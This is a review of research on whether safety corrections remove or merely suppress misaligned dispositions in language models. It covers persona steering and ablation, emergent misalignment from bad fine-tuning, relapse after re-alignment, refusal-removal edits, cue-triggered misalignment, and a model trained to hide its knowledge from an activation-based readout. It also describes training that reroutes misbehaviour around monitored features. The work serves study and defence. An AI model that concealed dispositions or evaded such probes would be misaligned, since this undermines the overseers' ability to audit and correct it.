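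The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, so ablating it might have worked by disturbing the assistant role. To check this, Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the experiment. The rate was again 0.0%.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data, which was giving bad financial advice. It gave such advice in 90.2% of the relevant tests after ordinary training, but in none after training with the ablation. Nadaf measured both behaviors with the same alignment score, so anything that makes answers more aligned in general would lower both rates. Reckless financial advice may also be part of the broader disposition. But the ablation may have kept the model from learning to play any bad character, and Nadaf didn't test whether it could still write one.

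The random control also has a weakness, because a random subspace carries very little of a typical activation, considerably less than the persona subspace does. Ablating another heavily used subspace might have had a similar effect, but Nadaf didn't test this.

Ablation was much less effective on a model that was already misaligned. It lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of 36%, while ablating a random subspace left the rate at 28.2%. The model may have had other ways to produce the behavior by then, or ablation may be less effective once training is over. The model gave the remaining misaligned answers with its persona component set to zero at three layers, so a corrected model could show no sign of the persona at those layers and still be misaligned.

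Nadaf found that blocking the part of each weight update that would write along the subspace made almost no difference: the misalignment rate was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Training can thus strengthen a persona's influence without writing directly along its direction, for example by changing earlier layers that feed into later ones.

### A test for removal

Nadaf also proposed a steering test to tell whether an edit removes a persona or only suppresses it. He applied the test to an edited copy of the ordinary model in four steps.

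1. **Edit the weights.** At each of the three chosen layers, Nadaf changed the two matrices that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write anything along the persona subspace.
2. **Find the onset.** He steered the edited and unedited models with doses from 0 to 0.30 and noted the lowest dose at which misbehavior clearly increased.
3. **Compare the slopes.** He measured how quickly misbehavior grew with the dose in each model.
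4. **Extract the persona again.** He repeated the search for a persona in the edited model, in case it had moved to a new direction.

Instead of judging new answers, he used 75 questions that each had one fixed misaligned answer and one fixed aligned answer, and computed the *margin*

$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer}).$$

The onset is the lowest dose that raises a model's average margin by more than 4 over its average without steering. A rise of 4 makes the misaligned answer about 55 times more likely relative to the aligned one, since $e^4 \approx 55$.

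If the edit had removed the persona, steering should have had less effect on the edited model. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the rise in the margin.

| Dose | Unedited model | Edited model after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.075 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.225 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 5 |
| **Onset** | **0.15** | **0.30** |
| **Slope of best-fitting line** | **69.3** | **17.3** |

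In this example, the edited model needs twice the dose to reach onset, and the ratio of the slopes is 17.3 / 69.3, or 0.25.

Nadaf's real results were very different. Both models reached onset at 0.15. The slope was 62.9 in the unedited model and 76.4 in the edited one, a ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.37), so the edited model was slightly easier to steer. Steering it in a random direction barely changed the margin and never reached onset.

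The persona hadn't moved to a different subspace either. About 97% of the newly extracted direction, measured by squared length, lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. At layer 18, for instance, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with its projection onto the old subspace, so the share inside was $0.987^2$, or about 97.4%. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the persona without removing it.

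### What the test can and can't show

This edit had little chance of passing the test. It changed what six matrices write to the residual stream, but steering adds the persona direction to the stream directly. The later layers that respond to the direction were almost unchanged, so the two models should have needed similar doses. The other 90 matrices that write to the stream could still produce the persona, which helps explain why Nadaf found it again. The test would be more informative for re-alignment training, which can change any part of the network that responds to the persona.

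Nadaf also ran the test on a model that had never been misaligned, so it measured whether the edit took away an ordinary model's ability to adopt the persona under steering, not whether it removed an acquired disposition. The edit counts as a failure if the edited model needs the same dose as the unedited one, but it would be a good result if a re-aligned model needed the same dose as the original, because the correction would have left it no easier to steer than a model without the bad training.

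Developers could aim for a model that is harder to steer into misbehavior than the original. But this is a stricter goal than removing what the bad training added, and it might make the model worse at writing villains or recognizing manipulation.

The test also measured only margins between fixed answers. At every dose, the misaligned answers remained less likely on average than the aligned ones, and Nadaf did not have the edited model write its own answers. He checked for general damage by measuring how well the edited model predicted ordinary text, but he gives no score for the unedited model, so the check can rule out only severe damage.

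Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt meant to bring the behavior back without steering. The result is unclear because the main text reports that the margin crossed the onset threshold, while the appendix reports that it did not.

For a different edit, Nadaf did start with misaligned models, using three published versions of the model trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that this training had made. Training had raised the margin by about 30 in each version, and the subtraction lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.15. The component made up just 0.3% of the size of the weight changes, so the edit left nearly all of them in place.

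Removing a persona by editing weights may still be possible despite these failures. All of the edits assumed that the directions read from activations are also the right ones to delete from the weights. Nadaf found that the changes in the three misaligned models were concentrated in another set of weight directions, which he did not try to edit after training.

### Moving a persona between models

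In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a persona direction from one model and injected it into another. They worked mainly with 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family and computed the direction from misaligned and aligned answers, much like a persona vector. The second model shared only its pre-training with the first, so any misbehavior it showed could not be left over from the first model's bad training.

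Across three training runs, the transplant produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a larger test of one run, the rate was 3.55% with the persona direction, 0.90% with a random direction and 0.55% without steering. A sentiment direction, unrelated to misalignment, gave 0.38%. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth run because its model gave only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to compute a direction.

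The effect is specific to the persona but much smaller than Nadaf's 45.4%. The two studies differ in model size, layers, doses, questions and judges. Drake and Eberstadt also count incoherent answers in the total, which lowers their rates. A dose measured in one study therefore can't serve as the control for another. Researchers would have to steer both the never-misaligned model and the corrected one in the same experiment.

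Drake and Eberstadt also ablated a persona direction in a model misaligned by bad medical advice. The misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. As in Nadaf's experiment, much of the misbehavior remained when the model stayed coherent.

Ablating a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't reduce the medical model's misbehavior, so the choice of direction matters. Nadaf found that bad medical, financial and sports advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt, however, found a cosine similarity of only 0.57 between the directions for financial and sports advice, and it fell to 0.04 after they adjusted for directions in which all of the model's activations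 vary a lot. A tester who steers with a direction from the wrong kind of bad training might therefore miss a disposition that is still there.

### When steering brings nothing back

A failed attempt to restore misbehavior also needs a control. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all of a 32B model's weights on insecure code, it learned to write insecure code but gave almost no misaligned answers to other questions. Training only a small LoRA adapter on the same data made the model broadly misaligned, at a rate of 3.4%. The fully fine-tuned model might have developed the same misaligned persona and then learned to suppress it.

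Drake and Eberstadt steered the fully trained model towards the persona to test whether it had a hidden disposition, but they treat the test as inconclusive. The model's misalignment rate stayed at or below 0.25%, and the same steering also failed to affect an instruction-tuned model that they expected to misbehave. When they tried again with adjusted doses, the base model misbehaved but both instruction-tuned models still didn't. Nadaf's instruction-tuned model from the same family responded strongly, so the result may depend on where and how hard one steers.

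A steering test needs both a model that should misbehave when steered and one that never misbehaved. Without the first, a null result may only mean that the steering was too weak.

Drake and Eberstadt found better evidence in the training process. They tested the fully trained model at several points during training, and its misalignment rate never exceeded 0.75%. They also rebuilt the weight changes using only the largest components. If training had first strengthened the persona and then masked it with smaller changes, these partial versions should have moved towards the persona, but all of them moved away from it. This suggests that the fully trained model never acquired the persona, rather than acquiring it and then suppressing it.

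### Training can work around a constraint

Steering a model away from a persona during training can leave it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7B model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. The misalignment rate was 49.7% with steering, compared with an average of 24.2% without it, and the increase was similar in all three training runs. Steering with random directions gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

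Their explanation is that training compensated for the steering. Suppose that fitting the bad advice requires a shift of 1 towards the persona. If steering subtracts 1 throughout training, the weights have to supply a shift of 2. Ablation doesn't create the same pressure, because it sets the component to zero no matter how much the weights add.

Ablating the persona direction during training on insecure code reduced misalignment and preserved most of the narrow habit. Drake and Eberstadt trained a LoRA adapter on a 32B model this way, and the misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% for ordinary training and 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the random control. Nadaf's model lost its narrow behavior entirely, perhaps because reckless advice is closer to the persona than insecure code is. The insecure-code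 result comes from a single training run.

Steering a 7B model towards the persona while training it on insecure code produced no more broad misalignment than steering it in a random direction. A direction can therefore make a model misbehave during steering but do little to give it a lasting disposition. This is another reason not to treat the amount of steering needed to produce a behavior as a measure of how much retraining would bring it back.

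In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried a softer constraint that penalizes a model when bad training strengthens features linked to misalignment. They used steering to choose 20 sparse autoencoder features from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each feature had to make the original model misbehave when pushed one way and make a misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.

By design, each of these features can produce misbehavior in a model that never had the disposition, so a steering test that used one would need the same comparison of doses.

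For a feature that rises with misalignment, the method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max(0,\; z - z_{\text{original}})^2.$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation in the model being trained, and $z_{\text{original}}$ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when $z$ is above $z_{\text{original}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. For features that become less active with misalignment, the penalty applies only when $z$ is below $z_{\text{original}}$. The method sums the penalties over all 20 features.

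After one pass through a set of bad financial advice, the misalignment rate was 40% without the penalty and 2.8% with a very strong one, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction, from 38% to 3%, with little loss of coherence. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data. Across six fields, a strong penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average, while the models still learned most of the narrow bad behavior.

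With longer training, however, the misalignment returned. After two passes through the data at a moderately strong penalty, the rate was about 32%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then investigated how the misalignment had returned despite the penalty.

They first froze all the layers after layer 20, but the misalignment still returned, so training could get around the penalty without changing those layers. Next, they replaced the model's activations at layer 20 with those of the original model while the model generated answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so the signal behind it was already present at that layer. Finally, they repeated their search and found new features at layer 20 that could control misalignment. Penalizing both the old and new features kept the misalignment rate lower, which suggests that training had rerouted the behavior through features outside the original set.

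This is experimental evidence that monitoring only the known persona features can miss misbehavior. It doesn't show that the penalty had suppressed an existing disposition, because the model was training on bad advice throughout and could have been learning the behavior through a new route.

Nadaf's ablation held up better under longer training. After two passes through the data, the misalignment rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. Ablating a whole subspace may leave the model fewer ways to become misaligned than penalizing 20 features does. But the studies used different models and data, and two passes are a short test.

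### How far the results extend

Nadaf used a single 14B model, and Drake and Eberstadt's main results come from 7B to 32B models in the same family. Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with an 8B Llama model but also reduced misalignment in a 1B Llama and a 7B Qwen model. All of these are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and persona effects can change considerably with size. For example, when Drake and Eberstadt trained the smallest possible LoRA adapters on insecure code, the 32B model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, while the 7B and 14B models did so at most about 2% of the time.

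They also trained a 27B Gemma model on insecure code. It wrote about twice as much insecure code as before, but its rate of broad misalignment was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance. How easy a persona is to bring out may vary a lot between model families.

Some of the main findings also need to be replicated. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the medical persona in only one trained model, and Nadaf used only one random subspace as a control. Nadaf also extracted the persona from a post-trained model, so it is unclear whether the persona came from pre-training or post-training.

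None of the three studies measured the steering dose needed to bring misbehavior back in a model that had been misaligned and then re-aligned. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Rao and colleagues have already misaligned and re-aligned the chat model that Nadaf used, and Nadaf's results show how the original model responds to each dose.

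## Models that behave alike but were trained differently

The most direct way to find out what a correction leaves behind is to compare two copies of the same model. Researchers give the first copy only safety training. They train the second on harmful answers and then give it the same safety training. If both copies end up refusing almost every harmful request, researchers can't tell them apart by their replies. Any remaining difference in their activations, or in how quickly harmful behavior returns, comes from their different training or from chance.

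### The DangerLens twins

Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied toxicity in GPT-2, ran this experiment with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. They trained the *safety-only* model once on the safe answers. They trained the *exposed* model once on the harmful answers and then once on the safe ones. They repeated this three times at each size.

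They then gave the models 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each model complied with at most about 0.4% of them on average, so the twins behaved alike by this measure.

The safety training updated the weights only about 16 times, once every 64 examples, while the harmful training updated them 250 times, once every 4 examples. A developer's correction would normally be far longer and might leave less of the harmful training's effect.

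### Turning activations into words

To compare the twins internally, the researchers built DangerLens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words. For an activation $x$ at layer $l$, it computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,x).$$

The matrix $J_l$ estimates how a small change at layer $l$ affects the last layer. The model itself uses the function $\mathrm{norm}$ and the matrix $W$ in its final steps to turn an activation into a choice of next token. DangerLens keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

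The researchers did this while the models answered 800 harmful requests, 100 in each of eight categories such as privacy abuse and self-harm. They took measurements at the first token of each answer and 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.

Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then rated the words. Each prompt contained only the request, its category and one candidate word, and didn't indicate which twin the word came from. The model first rated whether the word named something concrete and relevant to the request, then assigned it a role, such as a harmful goal, a means of causing harm, recognition of a hazard, or a protective action. The final count includes only concrete, relevant words labeled as harmful goals or means of causing harm. If the list behind a refusal to write a scam email contained "phishing", "sorry" and "the", only "phishing" could count.

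### A small internal gap

The exposed models had more harmful words in their lists at all three sizes. Averaged over layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the network, the gap at 4B was 0.106 words per list, or roughly one extra harmful word for every nine lists of 20. The gap was about 0.07 at the other two sizes. In the 4B model, it peaked near the middle of the network at 0.255, or one extra word for every four lists.

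The gap was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of size and category. The exceptions were physical harm at 0.5B, and cyber abuse and attacks on identity groups at 7B.

The measured size of the gap depends on the translation method. In a check on one training run per size, the researchers dropped $J_l$ and applied the model's final steps directly to the activation, a simpler method known as the logit lens. The gap disappeared at 0.5B and fell from 0.121 to 0.052 at 4B and from 0.100 to 0.035 at 7B. When they used the original model's $J_l$ for both twins, the gap grew at every size, reaching 0.302 at 4B. The evidence that the twins differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much they differ, especially in the larger models.

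Some of the gap could also come from the wording of the refusals, because after the first token each model is continuing its own answer. If the exposed model more often wrote "I can't help with hacking" where its twin wrote "I can't help with that", words about hacking would be more active simply because of that wording. Comparing only the first position, or running both models on the same refusal, would remove this difference.

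A more basic limitation is that the judge receives only the request and the word, so it gives "phishing" the same label whether the model is preparing to write a scam or recognizing one. The count can show that a harmful concept is easier to read from the exposed model's activations, but not what the model uses the concept for. Human reviewers confirmed 107 of 110 words that the judge had rated as explicit hazards, but they checked only whether the words were relevant, not how the model used them.

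The researchers also give six examples from an exposed 4B model in which a word from the internal lists later appeared in a harmful answer. For instance, "phishing" was in 5 of the 72 lists behind one refusal, and the model used the word when it answered the same request after more harmful training. These examples are weak evidence because the researchers selected them for the match and didn't follow the same requests through the safety-only twin, and because almost any answer about phishing would use the word.

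### Retraining the twins

Yang and colleagues next trained both twins on the harmful answers and tested them on HarmBench after every 200 examples. The table gives the average share of requests each model complied with.

| Harmful examples | 0.5B safety-only | 0.5B exposed | 4B safety-only | 4B exposed | 7B safety-only | 7B exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
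| 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 400 | 27.0% | 31.6% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

Harmful behavior returned faster in the exposed models, most clearly at 4B. After 200 examples, it had risen 12.1 percentage points more in the exposed 4B model than in its twin, but the difference was gone by 800 examples. At 7B, the difference after 200 examples was 4.1 points, less than the 7 or 8 points by which results for the same kind of model typically varied between runs.

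These figures give a rough estimate of $S$, the ratio of the training each twin needs to reach the same rate. The exposed 0.5B model reached 25.4% after 200 examples. Its twin needed about 360, estimated by interpolating between the table's rows, so $S$ is about 1.8. The same calculation gives about 2.7 at 7B. At 4B, the safety-only model was still below 44.8% after 1,000 examples, while its twin reached that rate after 200, so $S$ is above 5 by this measure.

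The estimates are fragile because the curves are nearly flat after 200 examples, where a small change in the compliance rate corresponds to a difference of hundreds of examples. Most of the rise happened before the first test, so testing after every 10 or 20 examples would give much better estimates.

Even so, this is evidence of partial suppression, and it concerns a tendency to comply rather than a skill such as chess. At 4B, 200 examples raised the safety-only model's compliance from almost none to 32.9%, though it had never seen a harmful answer before. So most of the exposed model's rise to 44.8% would probably have happened without the old harmful training.

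### Does the internal gap predict the relapse?

If a larger internal gap meant a faster relapse, developers could estimate the risk without retraining the model. Yang and colleagues designed a test of this with 400 separate requests. For each training run and each category of harm, they planned to compare the internal gap before retraining with the difference in relapse after 200 and 400 examples. That gives 72 pairs of values from nine training runs. The paper describes the analysis but doesn't report its result.

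The published averages weakly suggest that a larger internal gap goes with a larger difference in relapse, but three model sizes are too few to establish a relationship. The 4B models had both the largest internal gap and the largest difference in relapse. The 0.5B and 7B models had nearly equal internal gaps, and their differences in relapse after 200 examples were 6.7 and 4.1 points, respectively.

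The experiment also lacks a control model given the same amount of extra training as the exposed models, but on harmless answers. The exposed models had 250 more weight updates than the safety-only models and had seen the 1,000 requests one more time. Either difference could make later fine-tuning faster, whatever the answers contained.

Plantinga and colleagues controlled for the effect of having learned any earlier language in their work on speech recognition. Models relearning a lost first language needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with a different language, and 14% fewer than models with no earlier language. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned that particular language rather than just any earlier language.

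They also tested whether the internal traces caused the faster relearning. They swapped groups of layers between models that had lost the language and models that had never had it, let the combined models adjust briefly, and then trained them on the lost language. Swapping the earliest layers, where the traces were strongest, reduced the relearning advantage most. A similar swap between the DangerLens twins could show whether the middle layers, where their activations differ, also cause the faster relapse.

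### Longer exposure, faster return

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied how long they trained a model on a behavior before reversing it. They trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in three stages, first teaching the behavior, then training against it, then teaching it again. They started the third stage from versions whose scores were closest to the original model's, so that the models began at about the same level.

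Models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster. This held for safe answers to harmful requests, positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, and emergent misalignment. Re-aligned models became broadly misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad data. This is the most direct evidence so far that re-alignment can suppress a misaligned disposition without removing it. However, models with a longer first stage also received more training overall, and again no control group received extra training on unrelated data.

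The researchers propose a reason why two models with the same score can relearn at different speeds. A score counts how often a model misbehaves, but not *how* it misbehaves when it does. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull of bad training data towards bad replies is

$$\text{pull} = \sum_i p_i\,(b_i - g_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is how often token $i$ comes next in the training data. The model assigns that token probability $b_i$ in bad replies and $g_i$ in good ones.

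Suppose two models each give bad replies 1% of the time, and the bad training answers all begin with "Sure". If the first model begins 30% of its bad replies and none of its good ones with "Sure", the pull on the first word is 0.3. If earlier training has left the second model beginning 90% of its bad replies that way, the pull is 0.9. The second model will initially move towards bad replies faster, although a test of 100 questions could hardly distinguish the two.

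The full theory also includes a term that represents a model's tendency to drift back towards its earlier state. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure either term directly in models of this size, so their experiments show only that the overall pattern fits the theory.

The relearning data can also distort a test like this. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of good and bad answers, much of the apparent speed of re-alignment disappeared. Comparing twins partly controls for this, because both train on the same answers and any quirk in the data affects both.

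Another approach is to retrain on harmless data, which can't teach the old behavior directly. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) does this after a correction meant to stop models from following cues in a prompt. It measures the share of the correction that 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning undo:

$$F = \frac{c_{125} - c_0}{o_0 - c_0}.$$

In this formula, $o_0$ is how often the original model follows cues, and $c_0$ and $c_{125}$ are the corrected model's rates before and after the fine-tuning. If the correction lowers the rate from 60% to 20% and harmless fine-tuning raises it to 30%, $F$ is 0.25. The researchers also adjust for how much the same fine-tuning changes the original model. After this adjustment, the 95% interval for one method applied to Llama was −0.021 to 0.346. The interval includes zero, so three runs were too few to tell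 whether any of the old behavior had come back.

### Behavior that returns without undoing the edit

A behavior can return even when the change that suppressed it is still in the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, which studied the opposite of a safety correction. They edited the weights of five chat models to largely eliminate refusals, then gave the models routine fine-tuning.

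The models refused 90% of harmful requests on average before the edit and 6% after it. They were then fine-tuned on a general set of example answers, only about one in a thousand of which was a refusal, and afterward they refused 61%. In every run, the fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit. Across all the experiments, the amount of a behavior that returned was not clearly related to how much of the edit the fine-tuning reversed.

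One of the models, SOLAR-10.7B, refused 60% of requests before the edit and 62% after the edit and fine-tuning. An unedited SOLAR that received the same fine-tuning refused 79%. The edit was therefore still having some effect, which a comparison with the original model alone would not have shown.

Refusals returned after some kinds of training but not all. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the average refusal rate was 7%, almost the same as right after the edit. The data and settings also differed, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself kept the rate low.

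The models probably kept much of what they had learned about refusing, since so few examples made them refuse again. To confirm this, researchers would have to fine-tune a model that had never learned to refuse in the same way. Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the refusals returned or test whether they still depended on the original refusal direction, so the models may have relied on other existing parts or built new ones.

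Someone auditing a safety correction could face the same problem in reverse. If a developer suppresses a harmful behavior by editing weights, finding the edit intact after later training doesn't mean the behavior is still suppressed.

### Telling concealed knowledge from erased knowledge

Two models can also give the same wrong answer when one has learned the right answer but withholds it and the other never learned it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a method from criminal investigation to tell them apart. In the original method, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

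For a language model, the details are the options in a multiple-choice question. Dingeto starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. He reads the activation at the last token of each option and computes an average difference:

$$w = \text{average of}\,\left(x_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

On a new question, he scores each option by its component along $w$ and takes the highest-scoring one as the answer the model recognizes. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often the readout was correct, and how often it was correct on questions the model didn't know.

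| Model | Correct answer found | Questions the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger is present | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Gives correct answers only with a password | 93% | About 30% |
| Corrected with "circuit breaking", a safety training method | 90% | About 30% |
| After unlearning | 39% | 35% |

The unlearned model had scored 85% before unlearning. In a separate run, Dingeto made a model unlearn only cybersecurity, and the readout on that subject fell to baseline. It also fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry, so the unlearning affected neighboring subjects. Results on other researchers' unlearned models were mixed. The readout fell to about the baseline for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, while for two versions of another model it fell from 91% to 46% and 51%.

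The readout clearly separates knowledge that a prompt or password can bring out from knowledge that neither can. Dingeto calls the second case erasure, but he concedes that a model can relearn some of what it has unlearned after light fine-tuning. If it relearns that knowledge faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the unlearning only suppressed the knowledge.

The main unlearning method tested works by disrupting the model's activations when it processes the forbidden subject. A readout that relies on those activations might fail even if the weights still hold most of the information. The readout also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. The clearest erasure result comes from a single run.

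A model can also be trained to defeat the test. Dingeto trained one to hide its answers and to remove the signal that the readout uses. The readout then found the correct answer only 34% of the time, about the same as for unknown questions. The model still answered correctly 71% of the time when its trigger was present. Without the trigger, it was right only 11% of the time, far below chance, so it must still have been computing the correct answer to avoid it.

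This kind of test is more useful for checking what a corrected model knows than what it tends to do.

### A network small enough to check

In a large language model, nobody knows exactly which weights carry a disposition. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network so small that they could follow a single feature all the way through. The network receives 16 numbers, compresses them into 4, and tries to reconstruct the original 16:

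$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b).$$

The matrix $E$ is the encoder, $U$ is the decoder, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because 16 features share 4 dimensions, the researchers could make two features, A and B, point in opposite directions. They then trained the network to stop reporting B while still reporting the other features.

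With the encoder fixed, this training usually made B's score so negative that ReLU set it to zero. The example below uses invented numbers, with a score of $x_B - x_A + b_B$ and a bias of −1. It compares two ways to restore the output: raising the bias to −0.1 and dropping the minus sign from the score.

| Input | Score | Suppressed output | Output with bias raised | Output with minus sign dropped |
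|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A = 0.8 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Raising the bias reveals a signal that was already there. Removing the minus sign also increases the network's output, but its output for B is then highest when only A is present.

The real networks behaved the same way. The researchers measured detection by AUC, here the chance that the network scores an input with B higher than one without it. Restoring one saved bias raised the average AUC across 100 networks from 0.505, close to guessing, to 0.815. Dropping the minus sign gave 0.159, far worse than guessing. Interventions on language models need the same check, because one that makes a corrected model hostile in every situation may have created hostility rather than recovered the old pattern of when the model was hostile.

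Restoring the bias didn't always work. In networks with an extra trainable layer, it raised the AUC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In networks with a smoother function in place of ReLU, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller, but the output still carried nearly all the information. The AUC stayed at 0.85, so there was nothing to restore.

The outcome also depended on which weights the suppression training could change. Samanta and colleagues compared networks whose encoder was fixed during suppression with networks whose encoder could learn. The table gives the AUC for detecting B in each group.

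| Way of detecting B | Fixed encoder | Trainable encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output after restoring the bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| More flexible probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |

For the trainable encoder, the first two tests would suggest that B was gone, but the more flexible probe still detected it with accuracy well above chance. Adding a little random noise to the hidden layer reduced that probe's accuracy to chance. A failed probe or a failed restoration therefore can't prove that a network has lost a feature.

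To test what weakens B inside the network, the researchers then took networks that had already stopped reporting B, unfroze the encoder, and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the hidden layer shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, even though nothing in this training penalized B's output. When they repeated the training with B always absent from the input, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2.

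Their explanation is that B interferes with the other outputs. If B is unrelated to the other features, its contribution $v$ to the hidden layer adds an error to their reconstruction:

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^{\mathsf{T}}Hv.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is how much B varies, $n$ is the number of features, and $H$ describes how strongly the other outputs respond to B's contribution. Training reduces the error by shrinking $v$. The formula assumes the rest of the network stays fixed, and the argument fails if B helps predict the other features.

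Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models work this way, and they didn't measure how quickly their networks could relearn B. But their result suggests an experiment on larger models, in which the DangerLens twins get a long period of ordinary training after the correction, and researchers check whether the internal gap and the difference in relapse both shrink. If both shrink, continued training could bring a correction that at first only suppresses a behavior closer to removing it.

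## Using internal signals alongside behavioral tests

A developer who corrects a commercial model usually has no matched model to compare it with. They have the corrected model, perhaps a copy from before the correction, and a limited budget for testing. Prompts are the natural place to start because they test the behavior the correction was meant to change. A well-chosen prompt can also expose behavior that a standard test misses, so internal signals are worth measuring only if they provide information that prompts don't.

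### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They asked the corrected model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt is harmless but resembles the coding tasks in the insecure-code training data.

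After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions (0% to 0.1%). With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*, misbehavior that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

The remaining effect is small: 0.41% is roughly 10 of 2,400 answers across three training runs, concentrated in two of the eight questions. Before any correction, a coding cue raised the misalignment rate of insecure-code models from 20% to 65%, so the good examples also eliminated nearly all of the cued misbehavior. A useful control would be to train the original GPT-4o on only the same 10,000 good examples. If that model also misbehaved occasionally under the coding prompt, the earlier training on insecure code would not be the cause.

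Cues matter far more when good and bad examples are mixed in one training set. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when 20% of the examples were insecure code. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave normal answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

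One can write the misalignment rate as the sum of two parts:

$$m = u + c\,k.$$

Here $u$ is the rate without a cue, $c$ is how much the cue adds, and $k$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. For the uncorrected insecure-code model, $u$ was about 20 percentage points and $c$ about 45. Further training on good examples brought both close to zero. Mixing left $u$ below 0.4 but $c$ above 20. A standard test measures only $u$, so the two corrected models would get almost the same score.

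*Inoculation prompting* can also leave conditional misalignment behind. This method takes training examples of bad behavior and adds an instruction that requests or excuses it. The model can then learn to misbehave only when it receives the instruction, which the developer leaves out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under quite different prompts, including one that told it to be as truth-seeking as possible. The original model did not give misaligned answers under these prompts.

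The cues that trigger a behavior can be hard to guess from their meaning. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models almost never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. The inoculated models said so nearly every time when given the inoculation prompt, and fairly often when given a prompt that told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

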